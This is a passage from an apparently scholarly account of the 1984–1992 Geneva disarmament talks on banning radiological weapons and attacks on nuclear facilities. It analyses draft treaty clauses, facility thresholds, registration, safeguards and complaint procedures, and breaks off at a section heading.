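Sweden responded with a draft for a single treaty, which became document CD/530. Horibe dates the draft 3 August, in line with the early August date on the copy printed by the Conference on Disarmament (1984), but Zaleski dates it 18 June. Delegates certainly had the text before August, because Sweden's *Answers to questions raised by the Federal Republic of Germany* (1984), dated 19 July, discusses the proposal. Most likely Sweden circulated the draft in the committee in June and the Conference issued it as CD/530 in August.

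Sweden wrote that the discussions since 1980 had deepened understanding but had also made some of the problems more intricate, and that it was time to return to "simple and straightforward formulas". It took Busby's draft as its basis and printed the two texts side by side, so that delegates could see what it had changed. Most of the changes were in the opening articles:

- Article I, paragraph 1, banned the release or spreading of radioactive material for hostile purposes so as to cause destruction, damage or injury by radiation. A party was to do this neither by using radiological weapons nor by attacking nuclear facilities, and never under any circumstances.
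- Article I, paragraph 2, banned the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, possession and transfer of radiological weapons.
- Article I, paragraph 3, banned helping or encouraging anyone to do any of these things.
- Articles II and III defined the weapons and the protected facilities, and set up a register of the facilities.

Sweden's order of clauses answered the objection about objects and acts. Busby's draft began with the weapon and added its use to the list of forbidden things. Sweden's began with the harmful act, treated a radiological weapon and an air raid on a nuclear facility as two ways of committing it, and then banned making and keeping the weapons as a separate duty. This gave the treaty a single subject, the hostile release of radioactive material, and made West Germany's complaint that the two halves had little in common much weaker.

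Sweden also said it had changed some earlier positions to find a compromise, and it limited protection to registered sites whose destruction could cause mass destruction. This made attacks on the protected sites more comparable to the use of radiological weapons, as a single treaty required.

The new wording may have left a gap. Sweden dropped Busby's separate paragraph on spreading material not designed as a weapon, presumably because it thought the general ban in Article I now covered this. But Article I named only two methods, and the definition of a radiological weapon still required the device or material to be "specifically designed". A state that scattered ordinary spent fuel with improvised equipment could have argued that it had used neither method. A few more words would have closed the gap, and Sweden had offered the draft as a basis for negotiation.

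Many delegations, including members of the Group of 21, thought the Swedish draft provided the best framework for negotiation. Others argued that trying to settle both subjects in one treaty could deadlock both. The United States replied that Sweden had essentially only rejoined the two issues. It considered the proposal of limited benefit because it brought back the problems of linkage without solving them.

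The American reply was correct about the form of Sweden's draft. The members disagreed about whether one treaty should cover both subjects, and the draft assumed that it should. A government that rejected a combined treaty would reject this one however well it was written. But separate negotiations assumed the opposite answer and would have let the weapons treaty go ahead without a ban on attacks, as the United States wished. The reply also did not answer Sweden's argument that the treaty would ban a single act, committed by either of two means.

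### The Soviet shift and the return to two groups

The committee went on discussing the Swedish draft in 1985, and most delegations kept to their positions. In June, however, the Soviet Union and its allies said they were willing to deal with both subjects in one agreement and could accept either form. The Soviet Union and the United States, which had jointly made the 1979 proposal, now disagreed on whether to link the two subjects.

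The shift did not produce a treaty, because American or British opposition was enough to block a combined text under the consensus rule. The Soviet Union also took little immediate risk, since it could support the Group of 21's wish for a combined text without having to sign anything while the United States refused. But the superpowers could no longer present separate treatment as the condition on which they had jointly brought the subject to Geneva.

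The committee's chairman also suggested elements for a draft treaty that year, grouped under headings such as scope, definitions, peaceful uses and nuclear disarmament. The committee attached them to its report.

In 1986 the committee divided its work by type of clause. One contact group took scope and definitions, another took peaceful uses and nuclear disarmament, and a third took verification and compliance. This kept the two subjects together, since the group on definitions had to consider both the banned weapons and the protected facilities. A disagreement about attacks could therefore hold up a clause on weapons in any of the groups. Horibe concludes that discussing attacks as part of the weapons treaty had its limits. At the end of the year the Conference recommended that members look for the best way to make further progress when they met again.

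The Conference gave up the unitary approach in 1987 and went back to dividing the work by subject. Contact Group A, under a Japanese coordinator, handled radiological weapons, and Contact Group B, under an Indonesian coordinator, handled attacks on nuclear facilities. The committee reviewed the work of both from time to time. Each coordinator kept a record of possible treaty clauses, which did not bind any delegation and was meant mainly to make later work easier.

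This arrangement resembled that of 1983, but this time the Conference set up both contact groups again every year until 1992. A government could help draft a clause in Contact Group B without agreeing that the clause would go in the same treaty as the ban on radiological weapons, or that there would be a treaty at all.

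## Which facilities would have been protected, and from what?

Contact Group B had to work out which sites a ban would protect and which acts against them it would prohibit. Delegations had argued about both questions in 1983, and their answers depended on what they wanted the ban to achieve.

### Purposes and scopes in 1983

According to the Committee on Disarmament, the group that discussed attacks that year listed four purposes a treaty could serve, alone or in combination: outlawing attacks on nuclear facilities as a form of radiological warfare, preventing effects like those of weapons of mass destruction, strengthening the facilities' existing legal protection, and helping nuclear energy develop safely. Many delegations favored the second purpose, which they thought matched the working group's mandate, but the group reached no consensus.

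Horibe thinks the other aims would also have run into trouble. Some governments strongly opposed adding to Article 56. Promoting the safe development of nuclear energy would have involved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires those without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Countries outside that treaty, such as India and Pakistan, would have been unlikely to welcome a ban built on it.

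Delegations also suggested five ways to set the scope of the ban. It could cover:

- all nuclear facilities;
- all nuclear facilities in developing states without nuclear weapons;
- civilian nuclear facilities only;
- civilian reactors above a certain power, and other civilian facilities holding more than a certain quality and quantity of radioactive material;
- all nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards.

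A ban limited to developing states would have protected Iraq's reactors but none of Japan's power stations. A ban limited to facilities above a certain size would have protected Japan's power stations but excluded most developing countries with reactors, since they had only small ones for research.

Delegations struggled to define "civilian" because some facilities could serve both peaceful and military purposes. Some concluded that the treaty should protect every facility, since nobody could reliably tell civilian ones from military ones. Others argued that all the facilities in states without nuclear weapons were civilian anyway. UN inspectors undermined that argument in 1991 when they found that Iraq had secretly built plants to enrich uranium for a bomb, as Carnahan recounts in *Protecting Nuclear Facilities from Military Attack* (1992).

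One delegation proposed considering "generic danger", meaning the danger that a type of facility poses, to help decide which types to protect and when protection would begin and end. Delegations generally agreed to exclude from protection warships, submarines, space vehicles and other weapons systems with nuclear installations on board.

### Three versions of the promise

By 1990 the coordinator's record had turned these ideas into treaty language. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of Contact Group B* (1990) contains three alternative versions of the main promise:

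- A ban on attacking listed sites. Each party would undertake never to attack the nuclear facilities that the treaty covered.
- A ban on attacking any nuclear facility, which would also forbid threats to attack one.
- A ban on releases. Each party would undertake never to "release and disseminate radioactive substances" by attacking a facility that the treaty covered.

All three versions contained the words "never under any circumstances", so none had an exception for military need like the one in Article 56. They differed in what they would have forbidden.

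| Act | Ban on attacking listed sites | Ban on attacking any facility | Ban on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing a listed reactor and spreading its contents | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bombing a listed reactor without causing a release | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Threatening to bomb a listed reactor | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Bombing a nuclear facility that is not on the list | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |

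A later attack shows why these distinctions mattered. In April 2024, during Russia's war against Ukraine, drone strikes damaged the containment of a reactor at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant but released no radioactivity, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025). A ban on attacking listed sites would have forbidden those strikes if Ukraine had listed the plant, but a ban covering only attacks that release radioactivity would not have.

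The clause on threats would have applied to cases like one Horibe reports from 2020, when a senior official of Azerbaijan's defense ministry warned Armenia not to forget that Azerbaijan had missiles that could hit the Metsamor nuclear power station with high precision. Of the three versions, only the ban on attacking any facility would have forbidden this threat.

That version was also the hardest for the nuclear-weapon states to accept. It had no list, so it would have protected the reactors that made plutonium for an enemy's warheads, even in a nuclear war. A general threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons might also have counted as a threat to the reactors in the target country.

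Sweden's 1984 draft banned the release of radioactive material "for hostile purposes". The 1990 text kept this ban but left out the reference to purpose, so an attacker could not have excused a release as a side effect, which the superpowers' 1979 text would have allowed.

In other respects, the ban on releases was weaker than Article 56, which requires a commander to weigh the risk of a release beforehand. The ban would have been broken only if a release occurred, so a commander who recklessly attacked a reactor without causing one would not have violated it.

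Some delegations doubted that protective zones around nuclear plants would work, and in 1983 one proposed instead that an attacker bear absolute liability, meaning liability regardless of fault, if an attack had severe radiological consequences. This proposal had a similar weakness, because although it might have made commanders more careful, it would have applied only after the damage.

### What counted as an attack

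The 1990 record defined an attack broadly, as any act by a state that "is designed to cause or causes, directly or indirectly", damage to or destruction of a nuclear facility; any interference, interruption, impediment, stoppage or breakdown in its operation; or the injury or death of any of its personnel.

The words "designed to cause or causes" covered both failed attacks and accidental ones. When Iranian aircraft raided Osirak in 1980, they damaged only ancillary buildings, according to VCDNP's *Prohibition of Military Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*. The raid would have counted as an attack even if they had hit nothing. A bomb that missed a bridge and hit a reactor would also have counted, so the definition would have made states responsible for the kind of accident that most worried West Germany's experts.

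The word "indirectly" widened the definition further. VCDNP notes that shelling around Zaporizhzhia has threatened the plant's outside power supply and the flow of cooling water to its reactors. Under this definition, an army that cut power lines several kilometers from a plant would have attacked the plant, because cutting them would have interfered with its operation. Depending on the target, the definition might also have outlawed the raids on transformers that West Germany's experts had considered a safer alternative.

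Read literally, the definition did not require force. It would have covered a state that refused to deliver fuel or spare parts to a foreign reactor, because the refusal would have impeded the reactor's operation. It would also have covered sabotage by computer. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant to treat a trade embargo as an attack, and a later draft would probably have had to exclude embargoes explicitly.

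The definition of an attack covered only acts "by a State". According to VCDNP's *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022), the Palestinian group Hamas fired rockets at Israel's Dimona reactor in July 2014 without success. Those rockets would not have counted as an attack under this definition. Another clause forbade parties to help "any person, state, group of states, or international organization" to act against the treaty. It was unclear whether a government that supplied a private group with rockets would have broken this clause, since only a state could commit an attack.

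Protection for people also covered only the plant's own personnel. In December 2024, a drone hit an official IAEA vehicle while the agency was rotating its staff at Zaporizhzhia. International inspectors do not work for the plant, so harming them would have been prohibited only if it also interfered with the plant's operation.

Neither main camp needed this definition of an attack. Some delegations listed the clauses they thought made up a complete and consistent treaty against mass destruction, and left the definition out. A delegation that objected to those clauses also called the definition inessential. It still stayed in the record, unchanged, until the talks ended.

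### What counted as a nuclear facility

The record had two definitions of a nuclear facility. The general one covered reactors and every other site that makes, handles, processes or stores nuclear material, including fuel. It would have included enrichment plants, fuel factories and probably small laboratories.

The other was a list of five types, and a facility also had to be on the register:

- nuclear reactors;
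- intermediate stores for spent fuel, where fuel waits for reprocessing or final disposal;
- reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel;
- waste deposits, including temporary ones;
- installations that produce or use intensive sources of gamma radiation, such as plants that sterilize medical equipment.

The list went well beyond the power stations in Article 56, as Sweden had wanted. But it left out the mixed-fuel factories and transport containers that West Germany had included in 1982. One suggestion in a footnote would have added plants that process nuclear fuel or enrich uranium.

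Numerical criteria then narrowed the list to large or dangerous sites. Figures in square brackets were alternatives the delegations had not agreed on.

| Type of facility | Requirement in the 1990 record |
|---|---|
| All types | Stationary and on land |
| Nuclear reactors | Designed for a thermal power that could exceed 1 [10] megawatts; had reached first criticality; not decommissioned |
| Spent-fuel stores | Designed to store more than 10¹⁷ [10¹⁸] becquerels |
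| Reprocessing plants | Designed to contain more than 10¹⁷ [10¹⁸] becquerels |
| Waste deposits | Containing more than 10¹⁷ [10¹⁸] becquerels |
| Gamma-radiation installations | Designed to contain material with a gamma output of at least 6 × 10¹⁶ [10¹⁷] becquerels × MeV |

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, which in a power station is about three times its electrical output. A reactor reaches first criticality when it first sustains a chain reaction. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so 10¹⁷ becquerels means 100 quadrillion decays every second. The unit for gamma sources is the number of decays per second multiplied by the gamma energy each decay releases, in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

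Some delegations also thought that protected facilities should have to serve peaceful purposes and be under IAEA safeguards. Others thought that the facilities should not be part of weapons systems. The requirement that facilities be on land excluded those in territorial waters and in the exclusive economic zones farther out, and some delegations wanted the group to consider these as well.

Contact Group B recorded no reasons for its figures, but they are consistent with one another. A reactor that has run steadily at 1 megawatt for some time contains very roughly 10¹⁷ becquerels of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, and a 10-megawatt reactor contains ten times as much. The lower and higher thresholds for reactors therefore correspond to the lower and higher thresholds for stores. The lower figure for gamma sources is also close to the gamma output of 10¹⁷ becquerels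 of cesium-137, a long-lived fission product. The drafters were probably trying to set one level of danger for every type of site, but were divided between two possible levels.

In 1992 Contact Group B dropped the higher of its two radioactivity thresholds for spent-fuel stores, reprocessing plants and waste deposits, so any of these holding more than 10¹⁷ becquerels would have qualified for protection (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). The group kept both thresholds for reactors and gamma sources, so a spent-fuel store might have qualified with a tenth of the radioactivity that a reactor needed.

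### The criteria applied to real sites

The criteria can be tested on reactors that states attacked before and after the talks ended. The table treats each reactor as if its owner had asked to register it, though Syria surely would not have, because it built al-Kibar in secret.

| Reactor and date of attack | Condition at the time | Covered at 1 megawatt? | Covered at 10 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
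| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Not yet fueled | No | No |
| Two power reactors at Bushehr, Iran, 1984–1987 | Under construction | No | No |
| 5-megawatt research reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq, 1991 | Had operated | Yes | No |
| 500-kilowatt research reactor at Tuwaitha, 1991 | Had operated | No | No |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Close to start-up | No | No |
| Power reactor at Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, 2024 | Shut down, not decommissioned | Yes | Yes |

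Osirak's planned thermal power, usually given as 40 megawatts, was large enough to qualify for protection under the treaty that Contact Group B was drafting, but the reactor had never reached criticality. The raid on Osirak, which did most to win support for a ban, therefore would not have broken the treaty. Neither would Iraq's attacks on Bushehr, which caused major damage. VCDNP points out that most attacks before those on Zaporizhzhia hit facilities that had not begun to operate.

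The requirement of first criticality makes sense if the aim is to prevent contamination. Fresh uranium fuel is only slightly radioactive, and a reactor's dangerous contents build up after the chain reaction starts. But under this requirement, a hostile government would have known exactly when its chance to strike would end. Israel had worked to such a deadline at Osirak without any treaty, and it later bombed al-Kibar shortly before that reactor was due to start. A country that wanted protection for its nuclear program would have had none in the years when an attack was most likely.

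The choice between a threshold of 1 megawatt and one of 10 would have mattered at Tuwaitha, the research center near Baghdad where Osirak also stood. Carnahan notes that Sweden's 1984 proposal would not have protected either of the reactors that American forces bombed there in 1991, because they were too small. A 1-megawatt threshold would have protected the larger one, so the 10-megawatt figure in the later record probably came from Sweden. The lower threshold would also have protected many other research reactors in developing countries.

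Large power reactors would easily have qualified for protection. One that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, 300 times the higher threshold. It would also have kept its protection while shut down for repairs or because of a war, as the reactors at Zaporizhzhia have been, until its owner decommissioned it.

Whether a spent-fuel store met the thresholds would have depended on how much fuel it held. Power reactors of the 1980s typically drew about 33,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of uranium, which leaves about 4 × 10¹⁵ becquerels of cesium-137 in each tonne of spent fuel. Counting only the cesium, a store would reach the lower threshold of 10¹⁷ becquerels with about 25 tonnes, roughly what a large reactor discharges in a year, and the higher threshold of 10¹⁸ with about 250 tonnes. Counting the other radioactive substances in the fuel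 would cut both amounts to a third or less. A pool holding several years' fuel from one large reactor would easily pass the lower threshold, and a big pool would pass the higher one too. The drafters did not settle whether a pool inside a reactor building counted as a store in its own right, which would have mattered once the owner decommissioned the reactor and left the fuel in the pool.

Stores and reprocessing plants would have qualified by their capacity, and waste deposits by their contents. A new reprocessing plant that had never handled spent fuel would have qualified, although bombing it could not have contaminated anything. An equally unused reactor would not have qualified, which was inconsistent if the purpose was to prevent mass destruction.

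Enrichment plants would have fallen far below a threshold of this kind. Natural uranium has about 25 million becquerels per kilogram, so a plant would need about 4 million tonnes to reach 10¹⁷ becquerels, more than the world had mined by 1990. Weapons-grade uranium is about a hundred times more radioactive, but a plant would still need about 40,000 tonnes of it, many times more than governments have ever made. The main danger from bombing an enrichment plant is chemical, because these plants usually process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, which forms a toxic acid when it meets moist air.

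The footnote that suggested adding enrichment plants to the list gave no threshold for them. Unless they were exempt from the radioactivity test, including them would have had no effect. Yet a government that feared a neighbor's weapons program had more reason to attack these plants than most other facilities. Iraq put most of its enrichment effort into electromagnetic separation, which needs no reactor.

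### Why the mass-destruction criterion divided governments

The mass-destruction criterion combined the ban on releases, the list of five facility types and the numerical thresholds. Its supporters said these clauses, most of the rules on the register and an optional marking for the sites formed "one complete and consistent set". This was the only full treaty that any group of delegations assembled from the alternatives in the record.

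Protecting only a short list of facilities had advantages. Measuring a reactor's power is easier than judging its owner's intentions, so the parties would not have had to decide which facilities were peaceful. Facilities did not need to be under safeguards to qualify, and on its face the list would have protected military reactors as well as civilian ones. This followed from Sweden's argument that fallout is equally dangerous wherever it comes from. A short list would also have been easier for armed forces to obey.

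The main technical objection was about containment. According to Horibe, Carnahan argued that Western reactors generally stand inside concrete structures that can survive considerable battle damage before anything escapes. The 1986 Chernobyl accident had revealed that many Soviet and East European reactors lacked such protection. Tests by Sandia National Laboratory suggested that a jet fighter could crash into an American nuclear plant without penetrating its containment. Early models of the VVER-440, a reactor widely used in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, were not built to withstand an airplane crash, and impurities in the steel had made their pressure vessels brittle. Chernobyl-type reactors at Kursk, in Russia, also lack serious containment, according to the *Remarks from IAEA American University Workshop*.

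If the treaty had banned only attacks that released radioactive material, the same attack might have been illegal at one plant and legal at another. An enemy could have wrecked the turbines of a well-built West German power station and cut off its electricity without violating the treaty, while a similar raid on an older Soviet design would have been illegal. The country that had spent more on safety would therefore have had less legal protection. Horibe concludes that Western states would have found it difficult to accept protection that depended on whether an attack caused radiation damage, or how much.

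This objection applies to the promise more than to the list. The thresholds were based on how much radioactive material a site could hold, regardless of its containment, so a plant with excellent containment would still have been listed. If the parties had promised not to attack listed sites, strong and weak plants would have had equal protection. The alternatives in the record allowed this combination of list and promise. But the supporters of the mass-destruction criterion had chosen the ban on releases, and the parties had not reached a compromise between the two promises by the end of 1992.

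Another dispute was over what the criterion would allow. Horibe lists the questions it raised: what counted as mass destruction, whether states could still attack facilities too small to cause it, and whether they could attack a large facility in a way that avoided it. On a plain reading, the ban on releases would not have stopped either kind of attack. An air force could have claimed it could bomb a power station's switchyard or cooling pumps as long as no radioactive material escaped. Such an attack is dangerous because a reactor that loses its cooling can melt hours later.

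The 1991 bombing of Tuwaitha shows how much this reading could excuse. Little or no radioactivity escaped, and Carnahan concludes that Article 56 would not have prohibited the attack even if it had applied to those reactors. The outcome alone does not settle that question, because Article 56 depends on the release an attack may cause. But the attack would not have violated a ban on releases, at least if nothing escaped.

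One delegation, not named in the record, objected more fundamentally that the criteria seemed incompatible with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. It called this rule *jus cogens*, meaning a rule so basic that states cannot set it aside by treaty. Its argument seems to have been that a treaty protecting only reactors above 1 megawatt would imply that attacks on smaller ones were acceptable, although the Charter already forbids attacks on both.

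The Security Council's response to the Osirak raid gave this argument some support. In 1981 the Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations", although the reactor had never operated and would not have met the later criteria for protection. Governments that had supported the condemnation could reasonably have worried that a treaty protecting reactors only after first criticality would weaken it.

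The legal argument is weaker than the political one. A treaty that forbids some attacks does not authorize others, and the record contained a clause preserving the parties' obligations under other international agreements, which would include the Charter. The Charter is also no substitute for a ban on attacks, because it allows self-defense, which Israel claimed in 1981, and force authorized by the Security Council, as against Iraq in 1990. When a war is lawful, only the rules on how to fight it can protect a reactor. A promise that applied "under any circumstances" would have bound both sides.

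In 1992 Contact Group B reviewed the three versions of the promise one by one. Delegations informally circulated two new versions, then withdrew them because neither attracted wide support. The three 1990 versions went into the final record unchanged, along with the claim that the criteria conflicted with the Charter.

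## Who would have certified a protected site and judged a breach?

Two of the three versions of the promise protected only facilities "covered by this Treaty", so somebody would have had to decide which ones qualified. Contact Group B gave this task to the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps its documents and passes on notices between its parties. The coordinator's record named the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and he would also have received complaints about attacks.

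### How a site would have reached the register

Listing would have been voluntary. A government that wanted a site protected would have asked the Secretary-General to register it and given him the type of facility, its exact location, and detailed specifications showing that it met the numerical criteria. The last version of the record, which the Conference on Disarmament included in its report for 1992, required the Secretary-General to start checking this information "without delay". He would use IAEA documents as far as possible, or other means, including a mission to the site when necessary. He would keep a list of experts for such missions, and the requesting state would pay.

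The check would have confirmed only that a reactor was where its owner had said and had the stated power, not what it was used for. The IAEA already held documents on the plants it inspected, so Japan could probably have registered a power station by correspondence, but a country that kept inspectors out would have had to invite a mission and pay for it.

Delegations disagreed about when a site should go on the register. Under one alternative, the Secretary-General would enter it only after confirming the information. Under the other, he would enter it and notify the parties at once, and any check would come afterward. The choice mattered because, in the definition that listed five types of facility, a site had no protection until it was on the register. If confirmation came first, a newly started reactor would have been unprotected until the experts had finished, and the text gave them no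 time limit. If listing came first, a government could have registered a command bunker as a waste store and kept it protected until someone checked. The record had no procedure for removing a false entry or for another party to challenge one.

Supporters of the mass-destruction criterion preferred confirmation first. That fits their aim, since a short list of dangerous sites is useful only if the sites really are dangerous.

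Once the register existed, the Secretary-General would have sent certified copies to every party at intervals and let them consult it at his offices. Owners would have had to report changes, and he would have checked these in the same way. An owner could also put a "Special Marking" on a listed site. Contact Group B did not say what the marking would look like, and one delegation thought it inessential and would have moved it into the clauses on the register. A marking can help a pilot or gun crew that sees the plant, but not a crew firing a missile at coordinates from far away. A headquarters with the register, however, could have entered the plant's exact location on its maps before the war.

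The scheme also depended on the IAEA, which did not control it. In October 1983 the IAEA's General Conference asked its Director General to report on progress toward binding rules against attacks. According to the IAEA's *Protection of Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes Against Armed Attacks* (1984), he wrote to the secretary of the Geneva body in November for information and received its annual report in December. The later draft allowed the Secretary-General to make an agreement with the IAEA, but a treaty between states could not oblige the agency to hand over its files. The agency's standard safeguards agreements limit what it may disclose about a country's plants, so the country that owned the plant would probably have had to consent. A government that had asked for protection had good reason to consent.

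### No-strike list or target list

A register of this kind can help an air force avoid nuclear sites, but it can also help one attack them. Listing the locations of large power stations would have revealed little, since they are visible for miles and commercial satellites were photographing them by the late 1980s. The specifications were more sensitive, because a list restricted to sites that could cause mass destruction, with the capacity of each store in becquerels, would have shown an enemy where a bomb could do the most radiological harm. Spent-fuel stores and waste deposits were less conspicuous than reactors, so their owners had more to lose by listing them. Yet the draft did not require the parties to keep the register confidential.

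The register would still have helped against the danger that most worried West Germany's experts, a stray bomb or shell, because an army cannot plan around a waste store it does not know about. The objection is strongest where the enemy wants the contamination, and the same experts had given several reasons to think that few governments would want it. The register would probably have prevented more attacks than it invited, at least among governments that intended to keep the promise.

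The treatment of unregistered sites is harder to defend. Under Article 56 an installation keeps its protection even if it is unmarked, but two versions of the Geneva promise would not have protected an unregistered site. Other law, including the UN Charter and Article 56, would still have applied, but an attacker could have pointed out that the owner had chosen not to register the site.

Some states had strong reasons not to register their sites. Israel has never opened its Dimona reactor to IAEA inspection or published an official account of its purpose. To register it, Israel would have had to state the reactor's thermal power, from which foreign experts could estimate how much plutonium it made, and perhaps accept an inspection mission. But if Israel left Dimona off the register, it would be conceding that an attack on the reactor did not break the treaty. India faced a similar choice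 over reactors it had kept closed to inspectors.

A promise not to attack any nuclear facility would have avoided both difficulties because it needed no register. But it would have left disputes over whether a building was a nuclear facility until after an attack.

### Three clauses on safeguards

Delegations who wanted to protect only peaceful facilities needed a way to tell which ones were peaceful. The obvious candidate was IAEA safeguards. The 1990 record that the Conference on Disarmament issued had three alternative clauses on them, and the same three were still there in 1992:

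- **Essential part of the proof.** The continued application of safeguards would "form an essential part" of the arrangements to verify that a facility was peaceful. Other evidence could count too.
- **Sole proof.** The application of safeguards would determine whether a facility was peaceful and remained so.
- **Irrelevant.** Safeguards would have "no relevance" to verifying whether the parties had kept their obligations.

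The table applies the clauses to four kinds of site, assuming that each met the numerical criteria. It also assumes that the treaty protected only peaceful facilities with either of the two clauses that made safeguards a test, and that it had no such test with the clause under which safeguards were irrelevant.

| Site | Essential part of the proof | Sole proof | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese power station under safeguards | Protected, unless other evidence counted against it | Protected | Protected |
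| Dhruva, an Indian research reactor without safeguards | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| American power station that the IAEA did not inspect | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Plant sterilizing medical equipment with cobalt-60 | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

The last two rows show that safeguards fitted the rest of the draft badly. The nuclear-weapon states had voluntarily offered civilian plants for inspection, but the agency inspected only a few, so most of their power stations would not have met the safeguards requirement. Safeguards cover only uranium, plutonium and thorium, so a cobalt plant could never have been under them, although it was one of the five types of facility the draft meant to protect.

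The Conference did not name the delegations behind each clause, but their interests are fairly clear. Non-nuclear-weapon members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty already had to admit inspectors, so a safeguards test would have protected them without requiring more of them. In 1983 some delegations called safeguards an effective existing criterion, and some expected control to be simpler if the ban covered only inspected sites, though they made an exception for sites in nuclear-weapon states. Governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could also see the ban as a reward for openness. A safeguards test would also have left the nuclear-weapon states free to target one another's military reactors.

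Countries with small programs and suspicious neighbors would have had a stake in whether safeguards were the sole proof of peaceful use or only an essential part of it. If they were only a part, a government could still have argued, as Israel did about Osirak, that an inspected reactor was meant for weapons.

India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil were members of the Conference but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan had let inspectors into some reactors they had bought abroad, but not into several plants they had built themselves. A safeguards test would have required them not to attack their neighbors' inspected plants, while leaving their own uninspected plants unprotected. To get the full benefit of a treaty about attacks, they would have had to accept inspections they had refused for years. Some delegations called the idea discriminatory in 1983, according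 to the report the United Nations printed that year. The complaint was fair, since the five nuclear-weapon states had no duty to open their own plants. Horibe considers the clause that made safeguards irrelevant to be the complete opposite of the other two, and doubts that the delegations could have reconciled them.

Supporters of a broad ban also argued on principle in 1983 that the treaty should verify the prohibited act, "not the mechanism of control on the potential victim". In most arms-control treaties, inspectors visit the state that has made the promise. Here possible attackers would have made the promise, but safeguards inspectors would have visited the country that might be attacked. Other delegations found this argument somewhat over-simplified. It is persuasive about judging a breach, because a reactor's fuel accounts have no bearing on who bombed it, but less persuasive about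 deciding which sites to protect, because the parties had to know what they were promising not to attack.

Both clauses that relied on safeguards faced a technical objection. According to one footnote, safeguards could verify only that nuclear material "remained in peaceful use", not that a facility was peaceful. Inspectors who check the fuel do not check whether the electricity goes to a shipyard or whether the engineers are learning skills for a weapons program. Even the conclusion about nuclear material could be wrong. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq had secretly irradiated undeclared uranium in the safeguarded reactor at Tuwaitha and separated a few grams of plutonium. The quantity was tiny, but the case showed that a reactor could be misused despite inspections.

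The two clauses also referred to a "peaceful nuclear facility within the meaning of the Treaty", a term the draft never defined. The draft's definitions covered what a nuclear facility was and what it handled, but not its purpose.

There was some room for compromise. Read literally, the clause making safeguards irrelevant applied only to compliance, so a treaty could have used safeguards to decide which sites went on the register and ignored them when judging an attack. A footnote in the record contains a similar suggestion, that if the treaty had to mention safeguards, they belonged with the rules on listing. In 1983 one delegation had also proposed protecting *at least* the safeguarded facilities, which would have made inspection one way to qualify and left others open. Neither suggestion solved India's problem unless facilities could in practice qualify without inspection.

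### Complaints without a judge

In 1983 one view was that verification did not matter, because it was enough to establish that an attack had happened. Unlike a hidden stock of weapons, an air raid leaves a crater. The supporters of the mass-destruction criterion may have thought the same, since they left the whole complaint procedure out of the clauses that they said made up a complete treaty. But the procedure remained in the record, and by 1992 it had these steps:

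1. The parties would make every effort to consult one another and solve any problem over the treaty.
2. A party that believed another was in breach could complain to the Secretary-General, and would include all relevant information and all possible evidence.
3. The Secretary-General would open an investigation. A fact-finding mission to the damaged site, and to any other appropriate site, was optional in one version and compulsory in the other.
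4. The mission would report to the Secretary-General, who would inform all the parties and send copies to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
5. A conference of the parties would meet. In one version it would meet if a party asked, to consider the report and possible courses of action. In the other it would meet immediately and adopt "such measures as may be appropriate".

Contact Group B left every time limit blank, both for opening the investigation and for the mission's report. By contrast, the parallel draft on radiological weapons gave the depositary one month to convene a committee of experts when a party asked for one, and allowed him to demand a report within ten days in urgent cases.

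The two drafts also gave the Secretary-General different powers. Under the weapons draft, he would investigate only if the evidence seemed to warrant it, and would then add his own "conclusions and suggestions for possible action". Under the draft on attacks, he would have to investigate every complaint but would not have to say who was right. The mission would find facts, the Secretary-General would circulate them, and the conference would discuss them. No clause made anyone responsible for declaring a breach or specified how the conference would vote.

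Governments had already struggled to agree on who would judge a breach. In the 1983 draft of the weapons treaty, one version of the fact-finding panel reserved a seat for each permanent member of the Security Council that joined the treaty. Another disputed sentence would have barred votes on matters of substance, so the panel could not have outvoted a member that rejected its findings.

States had also disagreed about who could complain. One clause in the 1990 record allowed a complaint only from a state whose own facility had been attacked or threatened with attack. Iran's 1980 raid on Osirak shows the weakness of that rule, since Iraq itself denied that the target was a nuclear facility. By 1992 only the broader rule remained, which let any party complain.

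The broad definition of an attack would have made the fact-finders' work easier, because they would not have had to prove that the attacker meant to hit the plant. They would still have had to reach the plant and find out who was responsible. The draft included a promise by the parties to cooperate, but nothing about safe passage through a war zone. IAEA experts reached the Zaporizhzhia plant in September 2022, six months after Russian troops seized it. After drones struck the plant in April 2024, the experts confirmed the damage but did not say who had launched them.

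A finding of guilt would not have led to any particular penalty either. The draft contained no sanctions and did not define the measures that the conference might adopt. The Security Council could impose sanctions, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto them. The Council had imposed none on Israel after the Osirak raid. Fact-finding by the Secretary-General also had a discouraging record. In 1984 he sent experts to Iran, and they confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in its war with Iraq, but Iraq went on using them until 1988.

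The one concrete consequence of a breach was that the parties would "provide or support assistance" to any party it had harmed. One delegation wanted to limit this assistance to radiological damage, which would have excluded a country whose reactor an enemy had wrecked without releasing radiation. Others wanted to extend it to attacks by states outside the treaty.

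## Why did the talks end without a treaty?

The talks ended when the Conference did not re-establish its committee on radiological weapons in January 1993. Under that committee, Contact Group B had worked on a ban on attacks every year until the summer of 1992. The Conference never formally rejected a ban, and no government had to explain why the committee was not renewed. The reasons therefore have to come from the record of the last years and from people who took part in the talks or studied them afterward.

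### Small changes, 1988–1990

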